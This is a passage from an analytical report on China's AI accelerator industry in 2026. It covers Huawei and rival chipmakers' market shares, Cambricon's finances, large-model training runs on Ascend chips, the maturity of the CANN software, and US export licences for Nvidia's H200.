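These figures exclude bonding failures. A factory can avoid most of the loss from defective dies by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones. It cannot do this when it bonds two whole wafers face to face, and half of a divided logic block is hard to test alone.

Heat is the other objection. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, or 0.07 watts per square millimetre. An Ascend that drew 600 watts over 800 mm² would produce about ten times as much heat per square millimetre. Folding it would put up to twice as much logic on the same footprint, and heat from one layer would have to pass through the other to reach the cooler.

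For these reasons Huawei planned three more generations of folded phone chips before the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030. The plan predates the announcements of September 2026, but the roadmap Wang presented then ended at the 980. Nvidia's Feynman generation is expected to have stacked logic in 2028, made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Two layers made on that process would together hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, while the Ascend 970's single layer would hold 137 million.

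China can still import most of the machines it needs for two-layer stacks. No export control lists the machines that bond whole wafers, made by EV Group of Austria, or those that place single dies, made by Besi of the Netherlands and Applied Materials. Most polishing equipment is also unlisted. Applied Materials cannot sell to Huawei or SMIC without a licence, so the European companies matter more. The machines for a third layer would be harder to get, because signals and power would have to pass through the middle die in vertical vias, and the controls cover machines for filling vias and some of those for etching them.

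Chinese companies appear to be buying hybrid bonders. According to Epoch AI, Besi made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter, though it also sells other packaging machines there. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. The MATCH Act as introduced would restrict sales of foreign bonders to plants owned by Huawei, SMIC and China's main memory makers.

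## Accelerators from companies other than Huawei

Huawei is one of 11 Chinese suppliers of data-centre accelerators that the research firm IDC tracks. The other ten own no advanced factories. Those that have lost access to TSMC or Samsung need wafers from SMIC, which gives Huawei priority, and all ten need memory and packaging that China cannot yet produce in sufficient volume. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes a widening gap between demand for computing power and the supply of these inputs.

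### Internet companies and independent designers

Alibaba and Baidu, which both run large cloud businesses, have their own chip companies. Alibaba's company, T-Head, released the Zhenwu 810E in January 2026. The chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM2e, memory two generations behind HBM3E. The main chip from Baidu's company, Kunlunxin, is the P800, and Baidu started up a cluster of 30,000 of them in 2025. Both companies use their chips mostly to answer queries, but The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had begun to train smaller models on its own chip and that Baidu was testing the P800 on versions of its Ernie model.

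The other two big internet companies have made less progress on accelerators. Tencent owns a large stake in the chip designer Enflame and is its main customer. Reuters reported in February 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was negotiating for Samsung to manufacture an inference chip, though ByteDance disputed the report.

Cambricon is the best known of the independent designers. Its main products are the Siyuan 590 and 690, which it sells for both training and inference. SMIC makes them on its N+2 process. Hygon makes server processors as well as accelerators. Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren design GPUs, a more general type of parallel processor that Nvidia also makes. Moore Threads says its S5000 has a top speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. Both figures match those of Huawei's Ascend 950PR, but the S5000 has only 80 gigabytes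 of memory, compared with 128 on the Huawei chip.

Investors have given these companies plenty of money. Moore Threads and MetaX went public in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren followed in Hong Kong a few weeks later.

### Market shares by units and by computing power

IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 are the best available count of the Chinese market. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the shares, and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives a total of 2.008 million accelerators. The table uses that total to estimate shipments by companies other than Nvidia and Huawei.

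| Supplier | Share of units | Accelerators shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head | 7% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | About 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | About 380,000 |

Nvidia shipped 44% fewer chips than a year earlier, while nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers shipped more.

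These shares count units, so a small inference card counts as much as Nvidia's B300. IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia's 678,000 chips would amount to about 100,000 H100e if they were all H20s, and about 1.5 million if they were all B300s. Huawei's 572,000 chips would amount to between 290,000 and 450,000 H100e if they were all Ascend 950s or 910Cs. In computing power, Huawei could therefore be far ahead of Nvidia in China or far behind it.

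According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu of Huawei claimed in September that Ascend already outsold Nvidia in China. He based this on Huawei's own data and admitted that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. His claim is inconsistent with IDC's count if he meant units sold in the first half of the year, but he may have meant revenue or sales since June.

Chinese suppliers' combined share of units had passed 50% by July, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). As the title indicates, they still do not have a majority of the most demanding work. A month earlier, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described the two companies as set to dominate China's AI servers. That seems to overstate Cambricon's position, since T-Head ships about 40% more chips than Cambricon does.

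### What the Entity List does to a chip designer

BIS put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019, Cambricon in December 2022, and Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023. The licence requirement that comes with a listing also covers the Cadence and Synopsys software that engineers use to lay out chips and check them before production.

The listings of Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads also invoke the foreign direct product rule, so TSMC and Samsung need a licence to make any chip for these companies, however slow. In 2023, unlisted designers could still give TSMC slower versions of their designs that stayed under the performance limits, as MetaX and Enflame did. Biren could not do this once BIS had listed it.

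Losing access to TSMC set Biren back a great deal. Its two-die BR100, announced in 2022 for TSMC's 7 nm process, was designed to perform 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which on paper made it slightly faster than Nvidia's H100, announced the same year. To move such a chip to another foundry, engineers have to redraw its layout to fit the new foundry's design rules, pay for a new set of masks and wait months for test chips. Moving from TSMC's 7 nm process to SMIC's N+2 is probably easier than most such moves, because the two are reputedly very similar. A company that used Samsung, which made Baidu's first Kunlun chip, has more to redo.

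The foundry due diligence rule and its November 2026 revision have reduced the advantage of staying off the list. If ByteDance still wants Samsung to make its chip, either ByteDance needs approved status from the US government or Samsung needs a licence, even if the chip is small. The list still matters for design software and simpler chips, but the general rules now impose most of the same restrictions on large accelerators.

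### Cambricon's 500,000 chips

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Cambricon planned to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output. Up to 300,000 would be Siyuan 590s and 690s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Cambricon called the reports untrue the same week (Wallstreetcn, *Reports indicate that the production of AI chips is expected to double*, 2025). TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for SMIC's N+2 capacity could sharply limit any increase.

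Cambricon doesn't publish shipment figures. When investors asked about the Siyuan 690 at a briefing in October 2026, chairman Chen Tianshi gave no numbers. He also denied that the company had ever mentioned a million chips to investors, a number then circulating as a forecast of its 2027 shipments (每日经济新闻, *明年芯片出货超100万颗？*, 2026).

Cambricon's revenue allows a rough estimate of its chip sales. The company took in 5.99 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and IDC's estimate of its market share implies about 100,000 chips, or 60,000 yuan (about $9,000) per chip. Its internal revenue target for the whole year is 13.5 billion yuan. At the same revenue per chip, that would mean about 225,000 chips, less than half of the reported chip target. After packaging losses of 20%, JPMorgan's forecast of 300,000 to 350,000 dies would be enough for a similar number, 240,000 to 280,000 single-die accelerators.

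The estimate could be too high or too low because IDC rounds its shares, and the true number for the first half may be anywhere from 90,000 to 110,000. If Cambricon sold more of its expensive 690s later in the year, the total would be lower. The average of 60,000 yuan is less than a quarter of what Huawei now charges for an accelerator card with HBM, which suggests that many of the chips in IDC's count are smaller models than the 590 and 690. Still, Cambricon would have had to ship 400,000 chips in the second half to reach half a million, and its revenue was only 13.5% higher in the third quarter than in the second.

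SMIC may have had enough capacity. Bloomberg put the yield on Cambricon's largest dies at about 20%. If a wafer holds 80 such dies, 16 of them work, and 300,000 chips with one die each would take about 19,000 wafers over the year, or 1,600 a month. Even if SMIC's advanced capacity is only 20,000 wafers a month, the order would have used just 8% of it. Cambricon's place in the queue therefore probably mattered more than SMIC's total capacity, and memory supply may have mattered as much as its place in the queue.

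### What Cambricon's accounts add

Cambricon's revenue is still growing fast, but more slowly than in 2025. That year it rose 453% to 6.5 billion yuan, and the company made its first profit since going public, according to its annual report, 寒武纪's *2025年年度报告* (2026). Year-on-year growth was about 160% in the first quarter of 2026 and 76% in the second. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026) attributes the slowdown to limited supply and domestic competition. Growth recovered to 104% in the third quarter, and Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) puts that quarter's revenue at $530 million, the highest since the company listed in 2020.

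Cambricon's inventory grew from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion at the end of September. Companies value inventory at what it cost them. *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026) reports a gross margin near 55% in the first half. At that margin, the chips Cambricon sold in the third quarter had cost it about 1.6 billion yuan. Its inventory would last more than seven quarters at that rate, and an eight-month production cycle explains less than three of them.

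One explanation is that Cambricon is preparing for much higher sales. 郑 (2026) reports in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that the company wants total revenue of at least 100 billion yuan from 2026 to 2028. If 2026 brings in 13.5 billion, the next two years have to average 43 billion each. At that pace and with the same margin, today's inventory would last about seven months, close to the length of the production cycle. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) also interprets the accounts as a sign that Cambricon is securing supply, citing prepayments of 3 billion yuan.

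The other explanation is that Cambricon has parts it cannot use yet, since memory and logic dies are worth little without each other. Chen said the company had written off about 500 million yuan in nine months, mainly because stockpiled raw materials were getting old. That is only 4% of the inventory, so the first explanation probably accounts for more of the stock. But Cambricon is taking a real risk, because Chen said it buys partly on forecasts, and customers had paid it only 141 million yuan in advance by the end of September.

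### Hygon, MetaX and Biren

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | First nine months | 14.96 billion yuan | +58% |
| Cambricon | First nine months | 9.53 billion yuan | +107% |
| MetaX | First nine months (company forecast) | 2.54–3.11 billion yuan | +106% to +151% |
| Biren | First half | $184 million (about 1.2 billion yuan) | Nearly +2,000% |

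Hygon has the highest revenue in the table, but that figure includes its server processors, so it is a poor measure of its accelerator sales. Hygon ships fewer accelerators than Cambricon, according to IDC.

MetaX expects a profit of 587 to 717 million yuan for the first nine months of the year, after a loss a year earlier. Nearly all of it came in the first half. By 郑's calculation, the third-quarter result could range from a loss of 25 million yuan to a profit of 105 million, although revenue at least tripled.

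Biren's revenue grew the fastest, but its growth matters least because its sales are still small. Its revenue for the six months was $184 million, up nearly 2,000% from about $9 million a year earlier, when it was still recovering from the loss of TSMC. Cambricon's revenue in the same six months was almost five times as high. If Biren's chips sold for as much as Cambricon's on average, Biren shipped about 20,000 of them. Its growth is therefore weak evidence of how decisively Chinese buyers have turned away from Nvidia, though *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) treats it as a sign of that shift.

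### Do too many designers share too little capacity?

Liang and Li counted 15 chip designers. The objection to having so many is that each design needs its own masks, test runs and months of work on yield. Separate software adds more duplicate work. Moore Threads, for example, has its own software layer, MUSA, which Hart judges to be years behind CUDA. A developer who has adapted a model to Huawei's CANN has to start over for MUSA.

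If the roughly 380,000 accelerators that T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon shipped in the first half each needed one large SMIC die, they took about 4,000 wafers a month at 16 good dies per wafer. At the defect rate used earlier, the same wafers could have supplied logic for 600,000 Ascend 950s, more than Huawei shipped in total. This is an upper estimate, because some of the 380,000 chips probably contain older dies from TSMC or Samsung.

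But Huawei could not have finished those chips without memory. As long as HBM is the tighter constraint, giving Huawei the other companies' wafers would mostly produce more of the slower Ascends that use low-power DRAM. The government could transfer the other companies' HBM as well, but that would only move the memory from one chip to another. Consolidation would raise output much more in a year when SMIC is the bottleneck. Under Epoch AI's forecasts of HBM supply, that could happen before the end of the decade.

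One reason to expect competition is that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud services and have good reason not to depend on it for chips, especially after its recent price increases. So far, the alternatives have not made accelerators cheap. Cambricon has a gross margin above 50% and is also raising prices, which is normal when every supplier can sell all it produces.

Guaranteed buyers have probably helped these designers more than competition has. ByteDance accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders, and T-Head became the second-largest Chinese supplier with Alibaba's cloud as a customer. A customer this large can assign its own engineers to the software and will tolerate a flawed first generation of chips, which few ordinary buyers would. The arrangement also closes markets to other suppliers. In its report, Bloomberg expected Alibaba to buy more from Cambricon,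 but each Zhenwu chip that Alibaba installs reduces its need for chips from others. Morningstar's *Cambricon Technologies Corp Ltd Class A Analysis* already links Cambricon's slower growth to gains by Huawei and by in-house chips. Chen disagrees. According to gmt8press' *Cambrian responds to the impact of self-developed chips from major Internet companies* (2026), he argued in April that internet companies design chips for their own core businesses, while Cambricon's chips suit many uses.

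The fragmentation matters more for training than for answering queries. Companies can answer queries on a mixture of accelerators, but developers want tens of thousands of identical ones for a large training run. T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin each ship enough chips in six months to build a cluster of that size, if a single customer got most of them. Biren ships 20,000 in six months, so it would have to send nearly all of them to one data centre.

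## Training large models on Chinese chips

When a company announces that a model works on Chinese chips, it can mean that the chips were used for pre-training, post-training or inference. Pre-training creates the model from scratch and takes most of the computing power. Post-training adjusts an existing model, for example to follow instructions, and inference runs the finished model. Chinese companies widely use domestic chips for inference, but as of June 2026, Shen knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on them (*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, 2026).

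Some developers have pre-trained large models on domestic chips, and Huawei and China Telecom have described their runs in technical papers. Those runs used Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, many of which contain TSMC logic and South Korean memory. The papers are therefore evidence about Huawei's designs and software, but not about Chinese chip manufacturing.

### Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, describes a model of the same name with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips, apparently 910Bs, because the team simulated that chip when designing the model. Huawei reported that the model scored 81.3% on the mathematics test AIME 2024 and 64.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier, scored 79.8% and 65.9%.

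Utilisation reached 30.0% on about 6,000 chips, up from 18.9% in an earlier configuration with about 4,000. Throughput rose 2.4 times, from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second, which is consistent with running 1.5 times as many chips at 1.59 times the utilisation. At the higher rate, processing ten trillion tokens would take 79 days.

DeepSeek-V3 is a good comparison because it is a similar kind of model of nearly the same size. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. That cluster took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, while Huawei's took 7.9 days with almost three times as many chips. Each H800 therefore processed about six times as many tokens per day as each Ascend.

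Utilisation explains only a small part of that gap. DeepSeek measured 39% to 44%, depending on how one counts the arithmetic, which is at most 1.5 times Huawei's rate. Most of the rest comes from the chips. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists a peak of 295 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the 910B, less than a third of the H800's speed. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format.

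### DeepSeek's failed R2 run

In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Financial Times reported the episode that August, citing sources who complained of unstable Chinese chips, slow connections between them and inferior software. Without a technical account of the run, outsiders cannot tell which of these problems stopped it.

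Pangu Ultra MoE shows that Ascends could train a model of roughly this kind at the time. But Huawei had designed Pangu for the chip, after simulating about 10,000 configurations, while DeepSeek had developed its methods on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek's failure is therefore better evidence of how hard it was to move a leading developer's training methods to Ascend than of what Huawei could do with the chip.

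### The runs of 2026

China Telecom's Xing 4 is the best-documented run of 2026. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by the company's Xingchen AGI Lab with Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology, describes a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. China Telecom pre-trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore, Huawei's machine learning framework. According to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), the chips were in Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, Huawei's 384-chip systems, so the run would have filled more than 21 of them. The company also streamed its training dashboard live for three days in November.

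云鹏 (2026) reports in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* that the released version, Xing4.1-Preview, scored 96.2 on the agent tasks of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash shared first place with 96.6. Both are the lighter models in their families, so on this test Xing 4 came close to the best models in a class below the largest. China Telecom is now training trillion-parameter models on Ascend chips.

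China Telecom gives no utilisation figure for Xing 4, but it reports the time per training step in a test on 1,024 chips with texts of 262,144 tokens. Engineers cut that time from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds, which means each chip processes about 167 tokens a second. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token then gives a utilisation of only a few per cent. The true figure must be higher, because the estimate leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes a lot of arithmetic in texts this long. The test is therefore not comparable with Pangu's 30%.

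Meituan, a food delivery company, reported a much larger run. Chi and Xu (2026) write in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 in June 2026 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. They also report that ByteDance pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. They do not name the chips' makers or give token counts or utilisation. If the Meituan figure is right, its run is the only one of these to use tens of thousands of accelerators, the scale of frontier training. If the chips were 910Cs, the cluster would have had the peak speed of about 40,000 H100s.

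Claims from other companies are harder to assess. iFlytek has said since at least January 2024, when it released Spark V3.5, that it trains its Spark models on Huawei hardware. Zhipu says it trained GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips, but GLM-Image is an image generator much smaller than a leading language model. Ant Group's 2025 paper on its 290-billion-parameter Ling-Plus model does not name the accelerators used for training, so readers cannot tell how much of the training ran on Chinese chips.

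| Model | Developer | What ran on domestic chips | Accelerators | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters | Huawei | All training | About 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% |
| R2 | DeepSeek | Attempted training, abandoned | – | – |
| Xing 4, 285 billion parameters | China Telecom | Pre-training | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Not given |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | All training | 50,000, maker not named | Not given |
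| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pre-training | – | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 | A team led by Huawei | Post-training | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Not given |

### What trained DeepSeek V4?

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and many reports connect it with Huawei, though mostly for inference. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before the launch, and Huawei had V4 running on its whole Ascend range on the first day. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to optimise the model but did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. None of this shows which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Two months after the release, Shen said that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips.

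In June, a team led by Huawei post-trained V4 on Ascends. The Shenzhen government said the team had used 1,000 910Cs and updated all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. With a common training method, the weights, gradients and related data take up 16 bytes per parameter, or about 26 terabytes in total. The cluster had 128 terabytes of memory, so the claim is plausible. The run shows that Ascends can post-train a model of this size, but post-training is much shorter than pre-training and gives faults less time to accumulate. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

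The training hardware behind other leading models is no clearer. The examples of models trained on domestic chips that Chi and Xu published in December don't include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro or any flagship from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. The examples appeared in a state-run newspaper, which would have had good reason to mention such a success, so the omissions are weak evidence that these companies trained on other chips, such as Nvidia chips in China or rented abroad.

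This may change with the next models. DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team is already training its next model on chips from sister company T-Head, Yicai (第一财经) reported in November.

### Missing and slow kernels

Accelerators run kernels, small programs for single operations such as multiplying two matrices. Researchers usually write and tune new kernels for Nvidia chips first, so a team that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips may find some missing. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes this problem for a model that reads and generates images. One import command redirects calls meant for Nvidia's software to Huawei's. But the model's image decoder relied on FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel unavailable on Ascend, so the team rebuilt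 that part. It also had to replace the kernel that runs the model's experts.

Other kernels exist but run slowly because of the chip's design. Ascends have "cube" units for matrix multiplication and "vector" units for most other work, such as normalisation, which keeps numbers within a suitable range. On each die of the 910C, the cube units can do 379 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the vector units 11.8 trillion 32-bit ones, a ratio of 32 to 1, compared with about 15 to 1 for the corresponding units on the H100. Work outside the matrix units therefore takes a larger share of the time on an Ascend. The kernels that send data between chips also run mainly on the vector units, which adds to the load, according to *StrataCL* (2026).

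Developers can reduce this problem by changing the model. China Telecom chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which meant larger matrix multiplications and fewer steps between them. Training throughput rose by about 10%. Huawei made the dimensions of Pangu's matrices multiples of 256 so that, even after being split among chips, the matrices would divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that its cube units multiply.

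A faulty kernel can also compute slightly wrong numbers without stopping the run. Engineers check for this by training a small model once with the old code and once with the new, then comparing the loss, a measure of the model's errors. In one such test by China Telecom, the two losses never differed by more than 0.00053 over eight steps on eight chips.

### Communication stalls and delays from the host

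Large training runs often use a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. Later groups sit idle at the start of a step, and earlier ones at the end. In a simple pipeline with p groups and m batches of data, the idle share of time is (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1), so four groups and eight batches give 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. Huawei reduced the idle share for Pangu from 19.0% to 10.5% by giving each group two separate sets of layers so that the group could start work sooner.

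China Telecom removed the pipeline. Each chip stores only part of every layer and collects the rest from other chips just before using that layer. This creates a lot of traffic, so engineers kept it within a SuperPoD, where the links are fast, and sent only gradients between SuperPoDs. In the 1,024-chip test, step time fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. The result supports Huawei's case for large scale-up domains, because the method depends on a fast network connecting many chips.

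Training a mixture-of-experts model like Pangu can also stall when many tokens in a batch need the same expert, because the other chips have to wait for the one that holds it. Huawei's software predicts the load and moves experts between chips, which raised utilisation by about 10% in relative terms.

The host processors, the ordinary server chips that prepare data and send tasks to the accelerators, can also cause delays. If one is busy with other work, its accelerator sits idle, and chips that depend on that accelerator's results may sit idle too. China Telecom reserved some processor cores for training and moved background programs to others. Throughput rose by 1% to 2% on 512 accelerators and by 5% to 10% on 8,192, so the problem gets worse as the cluster grows.

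Huawei measured the cumulative effect of four groups of changes on Pangu. The table converts its results into utilisation.

| Change | Utilisation afterwards | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% | – |
| Recalculate or move selected intermediate results to save memory, instead of recalculating whole layers | 21.9% | 16% |
| Communicate while the chips calculate | 24.3% | 11% |
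| Reduce delays from host processors | 28.2% | 16% |
| Combine several kernels into one | 30.0% | 6% |

None of these changes required a new chip. Reducing host delays helped about as much as the memory changes, and more than either of the other two steps.

### Number formats and hardware faults

DeepSeek-V3's training used 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) for most matrix multiplications, which doubles an H100's peak speed and saves memory. In spring 2026 Tom's Hardware called the Ascend 950PR the only Chinese-made AI processor that supported FP8. A developer that moves an FP8 training method to the 910C has to use 16-bit numbers instead. The 910C's 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's 16-bit speed, but only 39% of the H100's 8-bit speed. The developer also has to retest the training, because the number format affects its stability.

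Hardware faults reduce the time a cluster spends on useful work. 云鹏 reports that China Telecom's cluster was available only 81.8% of the time when it started up, which means it lost more than four hours a day. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei began regular inspections of the computing, network and storage equipment and found more than 150 hidden faults before handing over the cluster. Availability eventually reached 99.1%, or about 13 minutes lost a day. The figure comes from the companies, and *TeleChat to Xing4* includes no failure log to check it against.

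### How utilisation changes the number of chips

The number of chips a training run needs is

total operations ÷ (time × peak speed × utilisation).

Suppose a developer wants to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 15 trillion tokens in 60 days. At 250 billion operations per token, the run takes 3.75 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 720 quadrillion a second. A 910C has a peak of 780 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation it delivers 312 trillion, so the developer needs about 2,300 chips. At 20% it delivers 156 trillion, and the developer needs about 4,600.

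Downtime raises the number of chips the developer needs to 5,700, assuming 20% utilisation and 81.8% availability. A larger cluster will also fail more often and spend more time on communication, so doubling the number of chips may not make up for halved utilisation.

The example is close to the real range of utilisation, which runs from Huawei's starting point of 18.9% to the 39–44% DeepSeek achieved on Nvidia chips. By raising utilisation from 18.9% to 30.0%, Huawei cut the number of chips needed for a given run by 37%. For a company with a limited supply of HBM, that adds as much training capacity as a 59% increase in chip production.

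### CANN

Huawei first released its CANN software in 2018. The package includes a library of kernels, a compiler that arranges them into efficient programs, a runtime that starts them on the chip, and a library for communication between chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that another component, torch_npu, connects CANN to PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use. Developers can therefore keep much of their PyTorch code, but each operation still needs a working kernel.

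The same paper describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. It replaces large parts of the original code and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, which vary by release. Training software has a similar problem. When researchers publish a new technique for Nvidia hardware, somebody has to port it to Ascend.

In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source, and it later set a deadline of the end of that year. It promised only open interfaces for the compiler and the chip's virtual instruction set. Open code lets outside engineers find out why a kernel is slow and fix it without waiting for Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports more than four million CANN developers, but that number is weak evidence of how many can write a fast kernel or run a large cluster.

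The Ascend 950 should make porting easier, because its CUDA-like threads let engineers keep more of a kernel's structure when they port it from Nvidia chips. The Pangu and Xing runs used older chips, so they do not show how much time these threads save.

### Will forced use mature the software?

Export controls could help improve CANN, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies push it to its limits and report what breaks. Nvidia then fixes the problems and takes them into account in its next chips. If the controls push Chinese developers onto Ascend, Huawei gets the same kind of feedback, and better software attracts more developers.

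The documented runs support part of this argument. After Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei refined the same techniques, and *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative increase in utilisation on a smaller model, partly because that model needed less memory and communication. China Telecom has worked with Huawei on four generations of models over three years, and the two companies are now developing MindSpore 3.0 together. Improvements to shared software can help other developers, but a model's design choices, such as Xing 4's wide layers, help only those who copy them.

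Feedback has gone furthest in inference. Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (The Irish Times, 2026). On 1 December DeepSeek published the code of DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve models on Ascends, and said its own operations had proved the chips capable of inference at the highest standard (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, DeepInfer took a median of 277 milliseconds to produce the first token and then generated 138 tokens a second.

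Some of the work on serving models will carry over to training, since both need fast kernels for attention and mixture-of-experts layers. But training also needs kernels that compute gradients, communication across the whole cluster, and recovery from faults in runs that last for months, none of which serving a model tests.

The main evidence against the argument is Epoch AI's finding that Chinese labs use more domestic chips than before but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. The two best-documented training runs also come from companies with special reasons to use Ascend. Huawei makes the chip, and China Telecom is state-owned and had Huawei's engineers on the project. Neither run shows that an independent lab would choose Ascend for its most important model.

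Competition between Chinese chipmakers also divides the feedback they get from users. If Alibaba trains Qwen on T-Head's chips, fixing the bugs it finds improves T-Head's software but not Huawei's CANN. FlagOS, an open-source system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is meant to reduce this fragmentation and supports 35 chips from 21 makers. Chi and Xu report that engineers can use it to adapt a new model to 12 of those chips within a day. This helps, but the Pangu and Xing teams spent most of their effort on making their models fast, and much of that work was specific to one chip and its network.

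Software for Ascend chips will probably improve faster under the controls than without them, because developers who could easily buy Nvidia chips had little reason to put this much work into it. The increase in Pangu's utilisation shows how much speed engineers can recover on existing chips, but not whether they can keep up with CUDA, which is also improving. DeepSeek's V5 would be a better test than another Huawei model, since DeepSeek has already abandoned Ascend once and knows what the same work takes on Nvidia hardware.

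## Nvidia chips as the alternative: H200 licences and computing rented abroad

Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so their need for Ascend depends partly on what the US and Chinese governments let them buy from Nvidia. In 2026 the United States licensed sales of the H200, a chip it had previously barred, but China kept most of the licensed chips off the mainland. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips abroad, which American rules allowed until November.

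### From the H100 to the H20

The October 2022 rule barred chips that combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same processing performance. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a test and adopted the thresholds for TPP and performance density, which covered both chips. It kept the licence requirement for the whole of China, as National Law Review explains. Nvidia then designed the H20, with 15% of the H100's processing performance but more memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

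### The decision to license the H200

The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. In December 2025, after trade talks with Beijing and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. Trump wrote in a post quoted by ArcaMax that the United States would receive 25%.

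On 15 January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). It had previously presumed denial for these applications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,370 | 4.0 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | Yes |
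| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6.0 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | About 54,000 | 8.0 TB/s | No |

The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them. It may ship to China no more than half as much of each product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must also give BIS a list of the buyer's remote users from China and several other countries. Before export, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips.

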